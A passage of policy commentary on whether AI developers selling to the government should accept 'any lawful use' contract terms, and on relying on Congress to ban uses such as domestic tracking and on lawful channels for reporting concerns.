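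Some people think a developer that sells to the state should accept whatever the law allows, because voters can remove officials but not executives. Thayer, for example, objects to selling with reservations but not to refusing to sell. A developer that agrees with this view can still ask Congress to ban a use, as any citizen can, and its engineers may be more persuasive if they know firsthand how the armed forces use AI.

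This position is more attractive when the law already covers the use. If Congress enacts the Senate draft's ban on tracking people in the United States, a supplier could sign an "any lawful use" clause and still expect a limit on surveillance. Congress had not written that law in February 2026, so a supplier signing then could not have relied on it. Secrecy might also prevent the supplier from telling Congress what it had learned, so it would need a lawful way to report concerns, such as through an inspector general or a committee with security clearance.
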